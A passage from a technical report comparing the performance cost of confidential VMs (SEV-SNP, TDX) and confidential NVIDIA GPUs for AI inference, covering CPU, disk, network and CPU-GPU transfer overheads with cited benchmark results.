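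In a memory benchmark from Intel, peak bandwidth fell by an average of 2.9% under SEV-SNP and 7.9% under TDX. In the Phoronix suite of memory tests, the losses were 7.3% under SEV-SNP and 4.1% under TDX. The two benchmarks rank the processors in opposite order, so they give little reason to prefer either processor. Both SEV-SNP results are within the 2–10% range that Phoronix's *Evaluating The Performance Cost To AMD SEV-SNP On EPYC 9005 VMs* (2026) describes as typical.

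Changing to a newer processor can affect performance much more than encryption does. Microsoft reports 77% more memory bandwidth on its confidential VMs with fourth-generation EPYC processors than on those with the previous generation.

The study also ran two machine-learning programs on CPUs alone. Classifying images with AlexNet, a small neural network, took 3–5% longer in a confidential VM, whatever the VM's size. The results were different for BERT-Large, an early language model. The table shows how many examples it processed per second.

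| Virtual CPUs (AMD / Intel) | Ordinary VM, AMD | SEV-SNP | Ordinary VM, Intel | TDX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 / 8 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 3.5 |
| 32 / 28 | 8.2 | 7.8 | 12.2 | 11.1 |
| 64 / 56 | 14.0 | 11.7 | 21.6 | 17.7 |

In the largest VMs, BERT lost 16% of its throughput under SEV-SNP and 18% under TDX. These losses are much larger than the fall in memory bandwidth, so memory encryption can't explain them. Misono and colleagues traced the TDX run and counted about 99,000 calls to the host per second, most of them to set timers. The program's threads repeatedly slept and woke as they waited for each other's results.

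The calls account for little of the lost time. If each took 10 microseconds longer than in an ordinary VM, they would add about one second of CPU time per second, which is less than 2% of what 56 virtual CPUs provide. The rest of the loss probably comes from threads waking late, which delays all the threads that need their results. Misono and colleagues left the root cause to future work.

Their fix supports this explanation. They set idle virtual CPUs to keep checking for work instead of halting, and used the same setting on the ordinary VM. The loss for BERT fell to 2.3% on AMD and 4.3% on Intel. With this setting, the CPUs look fully busy to the host even when idle, so no other VM can use the spare time. That matters less for an inference server with its own dedicated cores.

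A milder version, in which a virtual CPU checks for a set time before halting, recovered most of the throughput. With a limit of 10 milliseconds, the TDX VM processed 21.0 examples per second, compared with 21.7 for an ordinary VM. But it kept the CPUs almost as busy as constant checking did.

SEV-SNP makes individual thread wake-ups only slightly slower on a well-tuned machine. In a 2025 test, Red Hat engineers pinned a two-CPU VM to reserved cores and gave it a real-time kernel. The longest wake-up delay they recorded was 62 microseconds under SEV-SNP and 49 in an ordinary VM. The 13-microsecond difference would barely affect a decode step of several milliseconds unless the threads had to synchronize many times during it.

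Tests on smaller machines gave similar results. *CONFBENCH* (De Murtas, D'Elia and colleagues) compared confidential and ordinary VMs on an 8-core Intel Xeon Gold 5515+ and a 16-core AMD EPYC 9124, each with 64 GB of memory. MobileNet, a network small enough for phones, classified 40 images at close to normal speed under both TDX and SEV-SNP. UnixBench, a general test of operating-system tasks, slowed by a factor of 1.14 under TDX and 1.23 under SEV-SNP. UnixBench spends much of its time starting processes and switching between them, which an inference server rarely does.

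The same group had first measured consistently high overheads on TDX with no obvious cause. A firmware update from Intel then made programs run up to ten times faster. Results from early TDX systems may therefore reflect faults that Intel has since fixed.

### Language models on CPUs

Chrapek and colleagues did the most detailed study of CPU-only inference. They ran Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters on two Intel servers, one with two 32-core Xeon Gold 6530s and the other with two 60-core Xeon Platinum 8580s. They used Intel's extension for PyTorch because it was the fastest framework they tried. On bare metal, vLLM was 50% slower and Hugging Face's library 100% slower, so the choice of framework affected speed more than encryption did.

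The main single-socket test, which produced the total overhead of 5.5–10.7% for TDX over bare metal, used requests with 1,024 input tokens and 128 output tokens. Across the whole study, throughput fell by less than 10% and latency rose by less than 20%. In the single-socket tests, each token took less than 200 milliseconds, a limit based on a human reading speed of about one word per 200 milliseconds. Five other models with 6 to 8 billion parameters, including Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B, had overheads of 3.1–13.1%.

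Chrapek and colleagues leave about 0.64% of the individual token timings out of their latency plots as outliers, which they attribute to variability in memory encryption. The typical figures should be reliable, but they show little about how slow the slowest tokens are.

Most of the extra time went into self-attention and the large multiplications that follow it in each layer. Both move a lot of data, which suggests that memory encryption is a major cause. Larger batches reduce the overhead because the server reads the weights once for many requests. Between small batches and a batch size of 64, the overhead of TDX over bare metal fell from 9–11% to 6% or less with 8-bit weights, and from 7–10% to 2% with 16-bit weights.

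The overhead also fell as prompts grew longer, up to 2,048 tokens. Beyond that it rose again because the KV cache became so large that the processor had to keep fetching it from main memory.

Intel's Advanced Matrix Extensions (AMX), instructions that multiply blocks of numbers at once, affected performance much more than encryption did. For 16-bit weights, AMX sped up inference by 1–4% at small batch sizes and by hundreds of percent at large ones. Chrapek and colleagues also report that it lowered the overhead of TDX, by up to 30% for latency and 2% for throughput. However, their chart compares every setup with an ordinary VM that uses AMX, so the overhead shown for a TDX VM without AMX includes the slowdown from not using AMX.

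In the most extreme result, TDX with 8-bit weights and no AMX lost up to 96% of its throughput because Intel's software had no fast 8-bit code for processors without AMX. A confidential Kata pod could have the same problem if its guest kernel or VM settings hid AMX from the server. It is therefore worth checking that the AMX instructions are visible inside the pod before blaming encryption for a slow model.

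The overhead was similar for a larger application. Chrapek and colleagues put a document-search system, including its database, entirely inside a TDX VM, and it ran 6–7% slower.

### Separating virtualization from encryption

Chrapek and colleagues used SGX, an older Intel feature that encrypts the memory of a single process and needs no VM, to check how much of the TDX overhead comes from encryption rather than virtualization. SGX was 4.8–6.2% slower than bare metal, within the 3.0–7.0% that TDX added to an ordinary VM. The two features work differently, so the agreement is only approximate, but it suggests that encryption and its checks add about the same overhead with or without virtualization.

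Tests support using bare metal as a stand-in for ordinary containers. *A Qualitative and Quantitative Analysis of Container Engines* (2023) found that containers add negligible overhead to computation, although Docker was 7% slower in a disk-reading test. *Performance Characterization of Containerized DNN Training and Inference on Edge Accelerators* (2023) found that neural network inference on small edge devices used less than 1% more energy in a container than on bare metal.

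Direct tests of Kata have mostly used workloads other than inference. *Shielded but Lightweight* (2026) compared Kata with the standard runtime, runc, on ARM, and Kata had the lowest web-server throughput at almost every file size. Serving files depends heavily on the network path, so this result is a poor guide to inference overhead.

A CPU-only model that fits in one socket would therefore probably run 6–11% slower in a confidential Kata pod on TDX than in an ordinary container, with somewhat less than half of the slowdown due to virtualization. These studies don't provide an equivalent breakdown for SEV-SNP, because Misono and colleagues used an ordinary VM as their baseline.

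### CPU or confidential GPU

A protected server may not need a GPU to run a small model. Chrapek and colleagues estimated the cost of generating a million tokens with Llama 2 7B on a CPU under TDX and on an H100 in confidential mode. They measured the CPU's speed on their own server and priced a similar machine at Google Cloud's spot rates, which are discounted prices for spare capacity. They measured the GPU's speed on a machine rented from Microsoft Azure.

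The GPU was much faster than the CPU but cost much more per hour. With one request at a time, it was up to twice as expensive per token, because most of its capacity went unused. The gap narrowed as batches grew, and at a batch size of 128 the CPU and GPU cost the same. Increasing the prompt length reduced the CPU's cost advantage even faster. At a batch size of 4, doubling the prompt length turned an 86% cost advantage for the CPU into a 10% disadvantage.

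A busy service would normally batch enough requests to make the GPU cheaper. The CPU is cheaper for small models with light traffic, but how much it saves depends on prices that change often. Chrapek and colleagues also favor the CPU on security grounds, because it encrypts its main memory and the H100 does not encrypt its own.

### When the confidential VM looks faster

Some tests have found that programs run faster with protection on. In *A Reproducible Evaluation of Confidential Computing for AI Inference in Public Clouds* (2026), Foschine, Takazono and colleagues ran bge-m3, a model that converts documents into lists of numbers for search, on Google Cloud VMs with 4 virtual CPUs and 16 GB of memory. They tested text limits from 256 to 2,048 tokens. The SEV-SNP VM processed 11.5–13.1% more documents per second than its baseline, and the TDX VM 4.8–5.9% more.

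Encryption adds work, so it is very unlikely to be the cause of these gains. A cloud customer picks a machine type, but the provider chooses the physical server. Two VMs of the same type can therefore run on servers with different firmware, or alongside other VMs that compete for memory bandwidth. If the baseline VM was on a busy server, it would be slower at every text length. The gains at all four lengths could then come from a single difference between the two servers.

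Foschine and colleagues list the same kinds of interference, say that they don't believe SEV-SNP improves performance, and conclude only that they saw no systematic slowdown. They didn't repeat their measurements, so they couldn't calculate a margin of error. Their result is compatible with a loss of a few percent. For example, a 5% loss would be hidden if the confidential VM's server were about 18% faster.

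On the same Google machine type, AMD (2024) found that SEV-SNP slowed a MySQL database by about 8% and a web server by 7%, with no clear difference for video conversion. Repeating the embedding test on many new VMs, alternating between protected and unprotected ones, would show whether the gain persists.

Tests can give odd results even with full control of the hardware. In one *CONFBENCH* test, a JavaScript program that repeatedly allocates memory took 42% less time under TDX. De Murtas and colleagues examined some of their faster cases and found more cache hits in the confidential VM.

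A badly configured baseline can produce even larger gains. In *Distilled Large Language Model in Confidential Computing Environment for System-on-Chip Design*, Dong, Feng and Wang (2025) compared a TDX VM with a Docker container on the same host, which had two Xeon Gold 6530 processors. This is close to the comparison an operator of ordinary containers would want. A DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters generated 25.7 tokens per second under TDX and 10.3 in the container. Dong, Feng and Wang suggest that TDX has a better-optimized CPU configuration.

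The container's results make that hard to believe. It ran a 3-billion-parameter Llama model at 2.7 tokens per second but a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model at 8.5, although a larger model should be slower. The container's threads may have been spread badly across the two sockets in at least some runs. Chrapek and colleagues used the same type of processor with more careful placement and found TDX slower than bare metal.

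## Tests of disk and network traffic

A confidential VM can lose more than half its disk or network throughput when it transfers data at full speed, because the data has to pass through memory shared with the host. This should hardly affect an inference server that has already loaded its model, because it moves very little data. The slowdown matters mainly when the server reads its container image and the model's weights.

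### One disk read and one packet

When a server in a confidential pod reads a file from a virtual disk, the disk can't write to the guest's private memory, so the guest kernel uses SWIOTLB, its allocator for bounce buffers. The Linux kernel documentation's *DMA and swiotlb* page describes most of the steps.

1. The disk driver asks SWIOTLB for space in the shared memory. One allocation holds at most 256 KiB, so the kernel splits larger reads.
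2. SWIOTLB copies the current contents of the destination into the buffer, even though the disk is about to overwrite them.
3. The driver puts the request in a queue that the host can read and notifies the host, which usually causes an exit.
4. The host reads the data from the SSD into the buffer and sends the guest an interrupt. If the virtual CPU has halted, the host has to wake it.
5. The guest copies the data into private memory and frees the buffer. If the disk is encrypted, the guest also decrypts the data.

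A write needs only the copy in step 2. An incoming packet takes much the same route as a disk read, except that the network driver sets up its buffers in advance. The host puts it in one of these buffers and interrupts the guest, which copies the packet out for the server to decrypt.

Copying takes CPU time in proportion to the amount of data, so it matters most for large transfers. Small messages are affected more by notifications and wake-ups, which delay each operation regardless of its size. The load on the buffers can also vary within one database. *Query Cost Model Calibration in Confidential Virtual Machines*, a 2026 study of databases on SEV-SNP, compared two methods of joining tables and found that one used the buffers steadily and the other in occasional bursts.

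The guest kernel reserves the buffer memory at boot because drivers can't wait for space to become free. A confidential VM reserves about 6% of its memory, up to 1 GiB. Kata's default 2 GB VM would reserve about 120 MB, and any VM with more than about 17 GB would reserve the maximum. If the buffers run out, a disk or network transfer can fail with a "swiotlb full" error. Newer kernels can add buffer memory while running, but only in pieces of a few megabytes, which is less useful for large confidential VMs according to the Linux kernel documentation. An operator can instead reserve more at boot.

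Most disk workloads shouldn't come close to the limit. The heaviest disk test by Misono and colleagues had 512 requests of 128 KB in progress at once, or 64 MB in total. That is about half of what a 2 GB pod would reserve, but only 6% of the maximum.

CPUs can also delay each other when they allocate buffers. *Linux TDX guest for plumbers*, by Kleen, Kuppuswamy and colleagues, identified a single lock, which only one CPU could hold at a time, as a significant bottleneck. Current kernels divide the buffer memory into areas with separate locks, normally one area per CPU. A CPU whose area is full has to search the others, so contention can return when the buffers are nearly full.

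### Network results

Misono and colleagues sent data between a guest and its own host, so no physical network card limited the speed. Their TCP test used 128 KB buffers, eight network queues and vhost, a feature that moves packet handling from QEMU into the host kernel. They also ran an ordinary VM with bounce buffers forced on, which separates the effect of copying data through those buffers from the other effects of confidentiality.

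| TCP throughput, in gigabits per second | AMD | Intel |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary VM | 90.8 | 301.7 |
| Ordinary VM with bounce buffers | 73.6 | 130.2 |
| Confidential VM | 71.9 | 119.9 |

AMD's SEV-SNP reduced throughput by 21% and Intel's TDX by 60%. Bounce buffers account for nearly all of both losses. The loss was larger on Intel partly because the ordinary Intel VM was so fast. On AMD, the ordinary VM used about 40% of its CPU time and the confidential VM used all of it, so the 21% drop in throughput understates the extra work.

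With small UDP packets (1,460 bytes) and a single queue, by contrast, throughput fell from 3.19 to 0.97 gigabits per second under SEV-SNP and from 5.51 to 1.02 under TDX. This happened because idle virtual CPUs kept halting, as with BERT in the CPU tests. Copying wasn't the cause, since ordinary VMs with bounce buffers still reached 3.97 and 4.76. When the virtual CPUs used polling, checking for work for a while before halting, throughput recovered to 4.01 under SEV-SNP and 3.75 under TDX.

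A ping took 17 microseconds longer under SEV-SNP than in an ordinary VM, and the increase under TDX was similar. With constant polling, both confidential VMs replied faster than an ordinary VM without polling. Red Hat's wake-up test isn't directly comparable, because it involved no disk or network traffic and ran alongside a stress program that may have kept the virtual CPU from halting.

The web server nginx is a closer match to the part of an inference server that handles requests. With 300 encrypted connections fetching a tiny page, it handled 10% fewer requests per second under SEV-SNP and 31% fewer under TDX. Constant polling reduced the losses to 4% and 10%. Memcached, an in-memory data store, lost 34% of its read throughput under SEV-SNP and 57% under TDX when it used vhost without TLS. With TLS, it lost 20% under SEV-SNP and nothing under TDX, probably because TLS took up so much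 of the work that it hid some of the difference.

The best network settings depend on the traffic. In *Policy-Compliant Cloud Storage Systems* (2026), vhost with eight queues raised bulk throughput from 12–14 gigabits per second to 145 in an ordinary VM and 102 in an SEV-SNP VM. But it slowed short requests to Redis, another in-memory data store, because the extra host threads interrupted the guest too often. The ordinary VM's rate fell from 1.34 million requests per second to 0.91 million, and the SEV-SNP VM handled 0.69 million with vhost. An inference server also sends short messages, but so few that settings for bulk traffic are probably better if it downloads its weights over the network.

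### Disk results

Misono and colleagues tested disks with fio, a standard storage benchmark, on a virtual disk backed by a whole SSD. For large sequential transfers, they used 128 KB blocks and four jobs with 128 requests in progress each. The SEV-SNP VM read 9.29 GiB per second, compared with 10.22 in an ordinary VM, and wrote as fast as the ordinary VM. TDX showed no loss, though its SSD was much slower. With random 4 KB reads and writes and 32 requests in progress per job, the average loss was 2.9% under SEV-SNP and 2.5% under TDX.

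With only one 4 KB request at a time, each operation took on average 16 microseconds longer under SEV-SNP and 54 microseconds longer under TDX. Polling removed nearly all of this delay. Neither the CPUs nor the SSDs were at full capacity in the throughput tests, so losses could be larger with faster storage.

Sommer and colleagues got such a result with the same model of SSD that Misono and colleagues had used on AMD. An ordinary VM read 13.4 GB per second, close to the SSD's maximum, while an SEV-SNP VM read 6.6 GB per second, a loss of 51%. Across a range of access patterns, the confidential VM reached at most 77% of the ordinary VM's read speed and 90% of its write speed. Reads need an extra copy, which may explain part of the difference between reads and writes. The SSD also writes at half the speed it reads, so the CPUs have more time to process each byte during writes.

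The confidential VM was slower in absolute terms than in the earlier study, so software and configuration must matter too. To find out which parts of the storage path were slow, Sommer and colleagues built CVM-Store, a storage library that controls the SSD directly, bypassing the guest kernel. Running time rose by only 8–16% when they added one more data copy to CVM-Store, but by 59–68% when they switched back to the kernel's driver.

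More parallel reads can also make up for a slow storage path. In confidential VMs of the same kind, CVM-Store loaded a 105 GB training checkpoint at 11.5 GB per second, and unencrypted ext4, a common Linux filesystem, came within 2.3% of that speed. CVM-Store isn't a simple replacement for storage in a Kata pod, because it needs an SSD assigned to the VM and programs have to call its library instead of using ordinary files.

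The disk test by De Murtas and colleagues is harder to interpret. Programs in six language environments used a standard copying tool to write and read 1 MB files. Under TDX this took 1.17 to 1.75 times as long as in an ordinary VM, and under SEV-SNP 0.89 to 1.12 times as long. De Murtas and colleagues suggest that bounce buffers caused the TDX slowdown. But files this small can stay in the guest's memory before they reach the disk, so the test may partly measure how long the copying tool takes to start.

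These comparisons all leave out the slowdown from moving a container into an ordinary VM, which can be larger than the further slowdown from making that VM confidential. In *Policy-Compliant Cloud Storage Systems*, an ordinary VM performed sequential 4 KB reads at 61% of the host's speed, and an SEV-SNP VM at 57%. Random 4 KB reads fell to 27% of the host's speed in both, while writes stayed at 95–99%. An operator moving a database out of ordinary containers might therefore lose much more speed to virtualization than to encryption. A server can read large model files in much larger blocks, which reduces the number of operations.

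### Parma's container tests

Parma, the design behind Microsoft's confidential containers on Azure Container Instances, is similar to a confidential Kata pod. An agent inside an SEV-SNP VM starts the containers and accepts only commands that the tenant has listed in an attested execution policy. In *Parma*, Johnson, Volos and colleagues (2023) ran the same containers without SEV-SNP, with SEV-SNP, and with both SEV-SNP and a policy.

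The Parma paper reports that Parma's policy typically adds less than 1% overhead to a container that is already in an SEV-SNP VM. SEV-SNP itself added much more. Redis lost 18% of its throughput, and a set of standard CPU benchmarks ran 13% slower on average. NVIDIA's Triton inference server lost 26% with one to four clients. The baseline was probably a container in an ordinary VM, because the host ran Windows and the containers ran Linux. The results are therefore closer to a comparison between ordinary and confidential Kata pods than to a comparison with a container on bare metal.

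Disk and network traffic explain only some of these losses. Johnson and colleagues attribute the Redis and Triton results mainly to slower address translation. The CPU benchmark that used the disk most showed the clearest storage effect. It ran 38% slower, which they attribute to the encrypted disk that holds the container's temporary files. The Triton loss is much larger than the usual 3–7% for CPU inference, possibly because the test used an older processor and early SEV-SNP software.

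### Storing images and volumes

An ordinary Kata pod can read its image and data volumes from directories that the host shares with it. A confidential pod can't trust those files, and it has three main alternatives.

Red Hat's method downloads the image into the guest's memory, so later reads avoid the disk path. The bounce buffers shouldn't slow the download much on a 10-gigabit connection, since the confidential VMs in the TCP test reached 17 to 20 gigabits per second even without vhost.

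The guest can also store files on a disk supplied by the host and encrypt them itself. CoCo supports LUKS, the standard Linux disk encryption, for this.

Parma takes a third approach, in which the host downloads the image and the guest checks each block with dm-verity, a Linux feature that compares data with a tree of hashes. The host can read the image but can't change it without detection, so the method suits public software better than secret weights.

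Sommer and colleagues measured read speeds for several of these methods, in GB per second.

| Protection on the disk | Ordinary VM | SEV-SNP VM | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.41 | 6.56 | 51% |
| LUKS | 10.33 | 4.10 | 60% |
| LUKS with integrity checks | 5.94 | 4.11 | 31% |
| dm-verity | 3.42 | 2.53 | 26% |

Integrity checks made LUKS much slower in the ordinary VM but not in the confidential VM, probably because another part of the path was already the bottleneck in the confidential VM. Dm-verity was the slowest even though it encrypts nothing. In the same study, the guest kernel encrypted data at about 6 GB per second but computed SHA-256 hashes at only about 1 GB per second. Both operations were at most about 5% slower in the confidential VM.

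These tests used a plain confidential VM. An encrypted disk could be slower in a Kata pod if the pod's VM lacks certain CPU instructions. Sommer and colleagues found that AES encryption ran about 50% slower in confidential VMs without them, and they cite a Kata bug report with a request for these instructions under SEV-SNP. An operator should check for them inside the pod, just as they should check for AMX before running inference on the CPU.

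At the measured speeds, reading a whole 10 GB image takes 1.5 seconds without disk protection, 2.4 seconds with LUKS and 4.0 seconds with dm-verity. But a server rarely needs every file in its image, and dm-verity checks a block only when a program reads it. Loading only the necessary parts can save far more time than faster encryption. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (2026) describes launching 8,192 ordinary containers on ten machines in a test. The containers started almost as quickly with on-demand loading as with images already on the machines, whereas full downloads delayed them during the first 20 minutes. A confidential pod could also load images on demand, as long as the guest checked each piece.

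### Bytes per request and bytes per model

A server that runs a 70-billion-parameter model might generate 5,000 tokens per second across all its users. If each request has a prompt of 2,000 tokens, or about 8 KB of text, and an answer of 500 tokens, the server handles ten requests per second. It sends each token in a separate message of about 250 bytes, most of it formatting, so each answer takes 125 KB and each request totals 133 KB. The server therefore moves about 1.3 MB, or 11 megabits, per second.

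The server sends 5,000 small messages per second, far below the roughly 107,000 packets of a similar size that the TDX VM received per second without polling in the UDP test. An extra 20 microseconds per message would be 0.4% of a five-millisecond decode step. Even if all of that time were CPU work, it would occupy only a tenth of one core.

With 16-bit weights, the same model takes up 140 GB, about as much data as a million requests, which the server would need 29 hours to handle. At the measured speeds, an ordinary VM would read the weights from an unencrypted disk in 10 seconds and an SEV-SNP VM would take 21 seconds, or 34 with LUKS encryption. These times don't include moving the weights to the GPU, which uses separate bounce buffers.

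If the weights come over the network instead, downloading them takes at least 112 seconds on a 10-gigabit connection, with or without confidentiality. On a 100-gigabit connection, the guest can become the bottleneck. At the speeds the TCP test measured on AMD, the download would take 12 seconds in an ordinary VM, 16 in a confidential VM with vhost, and 66 in a confidential VM without vhost.

Slower disks and networks should barely change the tokens per second of a chat server that keeps one model loaded. They would noticeably slow a server that often swaps models or searches a large document database on disk for every request.

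## Tests of the links between CPU and GPU and between GPUs

In confidential mode, GPUs do arithmetic at nearly full speed, but almost everything sent between the CPU and GPU or between GPUs takes longer. On NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs, each command from the CPU takes at least 12 microseconds longer, large copies can fall to a fifth of their normal speed, and the links between GPUs lose 10–18% of their bandwidth. The delay on commands matters most for a server that has already loaded its model, because one decode step can need hundreds of them. The tests all used plain VMs rather than Kata pods, and the speed comparisons all ran on Intel servers.

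### Why arithmetic keeps its speed

A GPU's processing cores and memory share one package, with connections so small that an attacker would struggle to tap them. NVIDIA therefore leaves GPU memory unencrypted (Yang, Sonji and Jog, 2025, *Dissecting Performance Overheads of Confidential Computing on GPU-based Systems*). PCIe and NVLink run outside the package, where someone with access to the machine could read or alter the signals. Once the server has loaded the model's weights over PCIe, the GPU reads them from its own memory, just as it would without confidential computing.

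Yang, Sonji and Jog ran several suites of standard GPU programs on an H100. With protection on, the GPU functions themselves took 0.48% longer on average. Asad and Grunseid found almost no effect on computation on the newer B200. The driver reserved 700 MB of the B200's memory, out of about 183 GB, for confidential mode.

Unified memory is an exception. It gives the CPU and GPU a single address space, and the GPU fetches data from CPU memory when a function needs it, so encrypted transfers interrupt the computation. In the H100 tests, functions that used unified memory ran 5.3 times slower than normal with protection off and 189 times slower with it on. This doesn't affect a server that keeps its weights and KV cache in GPU memory, but it could severely slow one that uses unified memory to run a model too large to fit there.

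### The test machines and who ran them

Asad and Grunseid used a server with two Intel Xeon 6767P processors and eight B200 GPUs. They work for Confidential AI, which sells protected cloud computing.

Verma and Drean (2026), in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, tested one server with eight B300 GPUs, which are also Blackwell, and one with eight H200s from the older Hopper generation. Both servers ran TDX. Verma and Drean work for Tinfoil, which runs models for customers inside confidential VMs. Both companies benefit if the protection appears to add little overhead, although Tinfoil published some unfavorable results, including decode steps that took more than twice as long. It ran most of its inference tests only once per setting.

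Two H100 studies help check the explanations. Yang, Sonji and Jog, at the University of Virginia, measured speed under TDX. Gu and colleagues, at IBM Research and Ohio State University, traced how NVIDIA's driver protects data on a server with SEV-SNP, but they were studying security and did not compare inference speeds.

### The time to submit one kernel

Asad and Grunseid wrote a small test program, cc_probe, to time kernel submissions without an inference server. One submission took 3.45 microseconds with protection off and 15.7 microseconds with it on, or 4.6 times as long. They report this as a 3.5× increase, which is the added time divided by the original time.

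| Study | GPU | Operation | Off (µs) | On (µs) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid | B200 | One submission | 3.45 | 15.7 | 4.6 |
| Verma and Drean | B300 | One of many submissions in a row | 7.4 | 26 | 3.5 |
| Verma and Drean | B300 | One submission, then wait for the result | 14 | 55 | 3.9 |
| Verma and Drean | H200 | One of many submissions in a row | – | – | 2.0 |
| Verma and Drean | H200 | One submission, then wait for the result | – | – | 2.6 |
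| Yang, Sonji and Jog | H100 | Average over standard programs | – | – | 1.4 |

The 12-microsecond increase on the B200 is best treated as a minimum, because Asad and Grunseid got about 31 microseconds per submission when they repeated the test with all eight GPUs in confidential mode. Verma and Drean similarly found that the overhead doubled on Blackwell, but not on Hopper, once a VM had more than one GPU, and they call the reason "a bit of mystery".

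On the B200, Asad and Grunseid found that synchronization, in which the CPU checks that the GPU has finished, takes about 1.6 microseconds with or without protection. On the B300, protection added 41 microseconds when the CPU waited for each result, but only 19 when it submitted many kernels in a row. The results probably differ because the B200 test had no work to wait for. When there is work, the GPU also has to report that it has finished, and Gu and colleagues found that it encrypts at least some of these reports.

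### From one submission to one decode step

Asad and Grunseid propose a simple formula for a decode step:

added time = number of submissions × 12 microseconds

They apply the formula to the vLLM test described earlier, which ran a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model on one B200 with eight requests at a time. The server records much of its work in CUDA graphs but splits them at every attention layer, which leaves about 185 submissions per step. At 12 microseconds each, these add 2.2 milliseconds per step. Without protection, a step took 4.51 milliseconds, which gave 1,772 tokens per second. With protection on, the formula predicts 6.73 milliseconds per step, or 1,188 tokens per second, and the measured rate was 1,179.

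The match is weaker evidence than it looks. The paper gets 185 by dividing the measured slowdown by the time per submission, then says this equals the number of pieces vLLM creates. It doesn't explain how Asad and Grunseid counted the pieces. If they didn't count them separately, the prediction would match regardless of what caused the slowdown.

The formula is also inaccurate for Asad and Grunseid's own test program, cc_probe, which imitates a 36-layer model with five matrix multiplications per layer and one at the end, or 181 submissions per step. By the formula, protection should add 2.2 milliseconds per step, but it added 3.7, or about 20 microseconds per submission. Later in the paper, they link the same vLLM slowdown to a different cause: the server stops while it copies each new token back to the CPU. Submissions and these copies could both contribute, but they can't each account for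 the full 2.3 milliseconds.

The formula also leaves out overlap. A CPU can submit the next kernel while the GPU runs the previous one, so a slow submission delays the result only if the GPU runs out of work. The performance model by Yang, Sonji and Jog accounts for this. In their tests, programs with long GPU functions finished in almost the normal time despite slower submissions, while launch time limited a program that made 1,611 launches with little work in each. At 15.7 microseconds each, 181 submissions take the CPU 2.8 milliseconds, so it can stay well ahead of the GPU if the GPU needs 20 milliseconds for the step.

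The formula is therefore most useful for small models that serve few requests at a time. Even then, the true increase could be nearly twice the formula's estimate.

### What a full CUDA graph saves

Asad and Grunseid ran cc_probe in eager mode, where software submits every kernel separately, and then with the whole decode step recorded as one CUDA graph.

| Mode | Protection off (µs per step) | Protection on (µs per step) | Ratio |
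|---|---|---|---|
| Eager | 2,644 | 6,358 | 2.41 |
| One full graph | 2,500 | 2,589 | 1.04 |

The graph removed nearly all of the overhead because the CPU sent one command instead of 181. It cut the step time by only 5% without protection, but by 59% with protection on. The last few submissions therefore slow a server much more in a confidential VM than on an ordinary machine, where a developer tuning the server could reasonably decide that they aren't worth removing.

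Real servers seldom record the whole step, so their results fall between the two rows. In the vLLM test, protection reduced throughput by 33% with the usual partial graphs and by 48% in eager mode. Verma and Drean found that eager mode added 25–35 percentage points to vLLM's decode overhead. They mention interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal activity while it runs, as an example of software that had to use eager mode.

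Combining several GPU functions into one larger function also reduces the number of submissions. Yang, Sonji and Jog tested this on the H100 with a fixed amount of GPU work and found that combining everything into one function wasn't the fastest option, because the first launch of any new function is much slower than later ones.

These savings should carry over to a confidential Kata pod, because the server and the NVIDIA driver create the graphs inside the guest.

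### Why does a submission take longer?

Encryption itself is probably a small part of the delay. In the vLLM decode test, the encryption library used only 0.5% of CPU time. Verma and Drean also report that most of the extra launch time came from setup before the encryption.

Asad and Grunseid attribute the delay to the GPU System Processor (GSP), a controller on the GPU that receives commands through an encrypted channel. They cite Gu and colleagues, whose study doesn't confirm this explanation. It found that the GSP communicates only with the part of NVIDIA's driver that runs in the guest kernel. Ordinary kernel launches happen mainly in the closed-source user-mode driver, also part of NVIDIA's driver, and the researchers could not see them from the guest kernel. If every launch sent a command to the GSP, they should have seen it when they traced that channel.

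Yang, Sonji and Jog instead blame TDX. They recorded the chain of software calls behind a single launch, which grew from about 37 to 52 entries with protection on. Some of the added calls set up shared memory and hand control to the hypervisor. Misono and colleagues found that such handovers take several times as long under TDX as in an ordinary VM. But a recording of one launch may include one-time setup. Hypervisor calls also wouldn't explain why the overhead doubles with a second Blackwell GPU but stays the same with a second Hopper GPU.

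Another possible explanation for the extra time is the route that commands take through the GPU. Gu and colleagues could trace this route only for commands that manage GPU memory. The driver encrypts such a command and puts it in shared memory. One channel on the GPU copies it into protected memory, decrypts it and starts it on another engine, and the GPU then returns an encrypted completion signal. Gu and colleagues suggest that kernel launches may take a similar route. If so, most of the extra time would go into passing the command between parts of the GPU, which would be consistent with the low CPU time for encryption.

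Repeating the launch test on an AMD server would help to show what causes the launch delay. In the CPU tests by Misono and colleagues, calls to the hypervisor were faster under AMD's SEV-SNP than under TDX. If these calls cause the delay, it should be shorter on the AMD server, but if the driver and the GPU cause it, it should be about the same.

### Copying data between CPU and GPU

For each copy to a confidential GPU, the CPU encrypts the data in software on a single core, and the GPU decrypts it in dedicated hardware.

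Asad and Grunseid measured copies of different sizes on one B200. A 4 KB copy ran at 0.13 GB per second and a 64 KB copy at 1.86 GB per second, so both took just over 30 microseconds. Encryption accounted for only 3 or 4 microseconds of that. The text and tokens of a chat request take up a few kilobytes, so their size hardly affects the copying time.

Encryption limits the speed of large copies. Copies of 64 MB reached 9.6 GB per second, while one core could encrypt at most 13.9 GB per second. The rate for copies to the GPU stayed at 10.2 GB per second with four threads and fell to 5.4 with sixteen, because the driver encrypts each GPU's data on one core at a time. Several GPUs can still copy at once, each with its own core. Yang, Sonji and Jog describe work in which Tan and colleagues modified the encryption and copying libraries to use several threads, so the limit comes from the current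 software.

Results vary widely between tests. In the table, pinned memory is CPU memory that the operating system locks in place so that a device can read it directly. Ordinary memory is the default kind, which the operating system can move.

| Test | CPU memory | Off (GB/s) | On (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid, B200, copies of different sizes | Not stated | – | About 10 |
| Asad and Grunseid, B200, later comparison | Not stated | 51.6 | 3.5 |
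| Verma and Drean, B300 | Pinned | 55.7 | 4–11 |
| Verma and Drean, B300 | Ordinary | 19.2 | 15.0 |
| Yang, Sonji and Jog, H100 | Either | – | About 3 |

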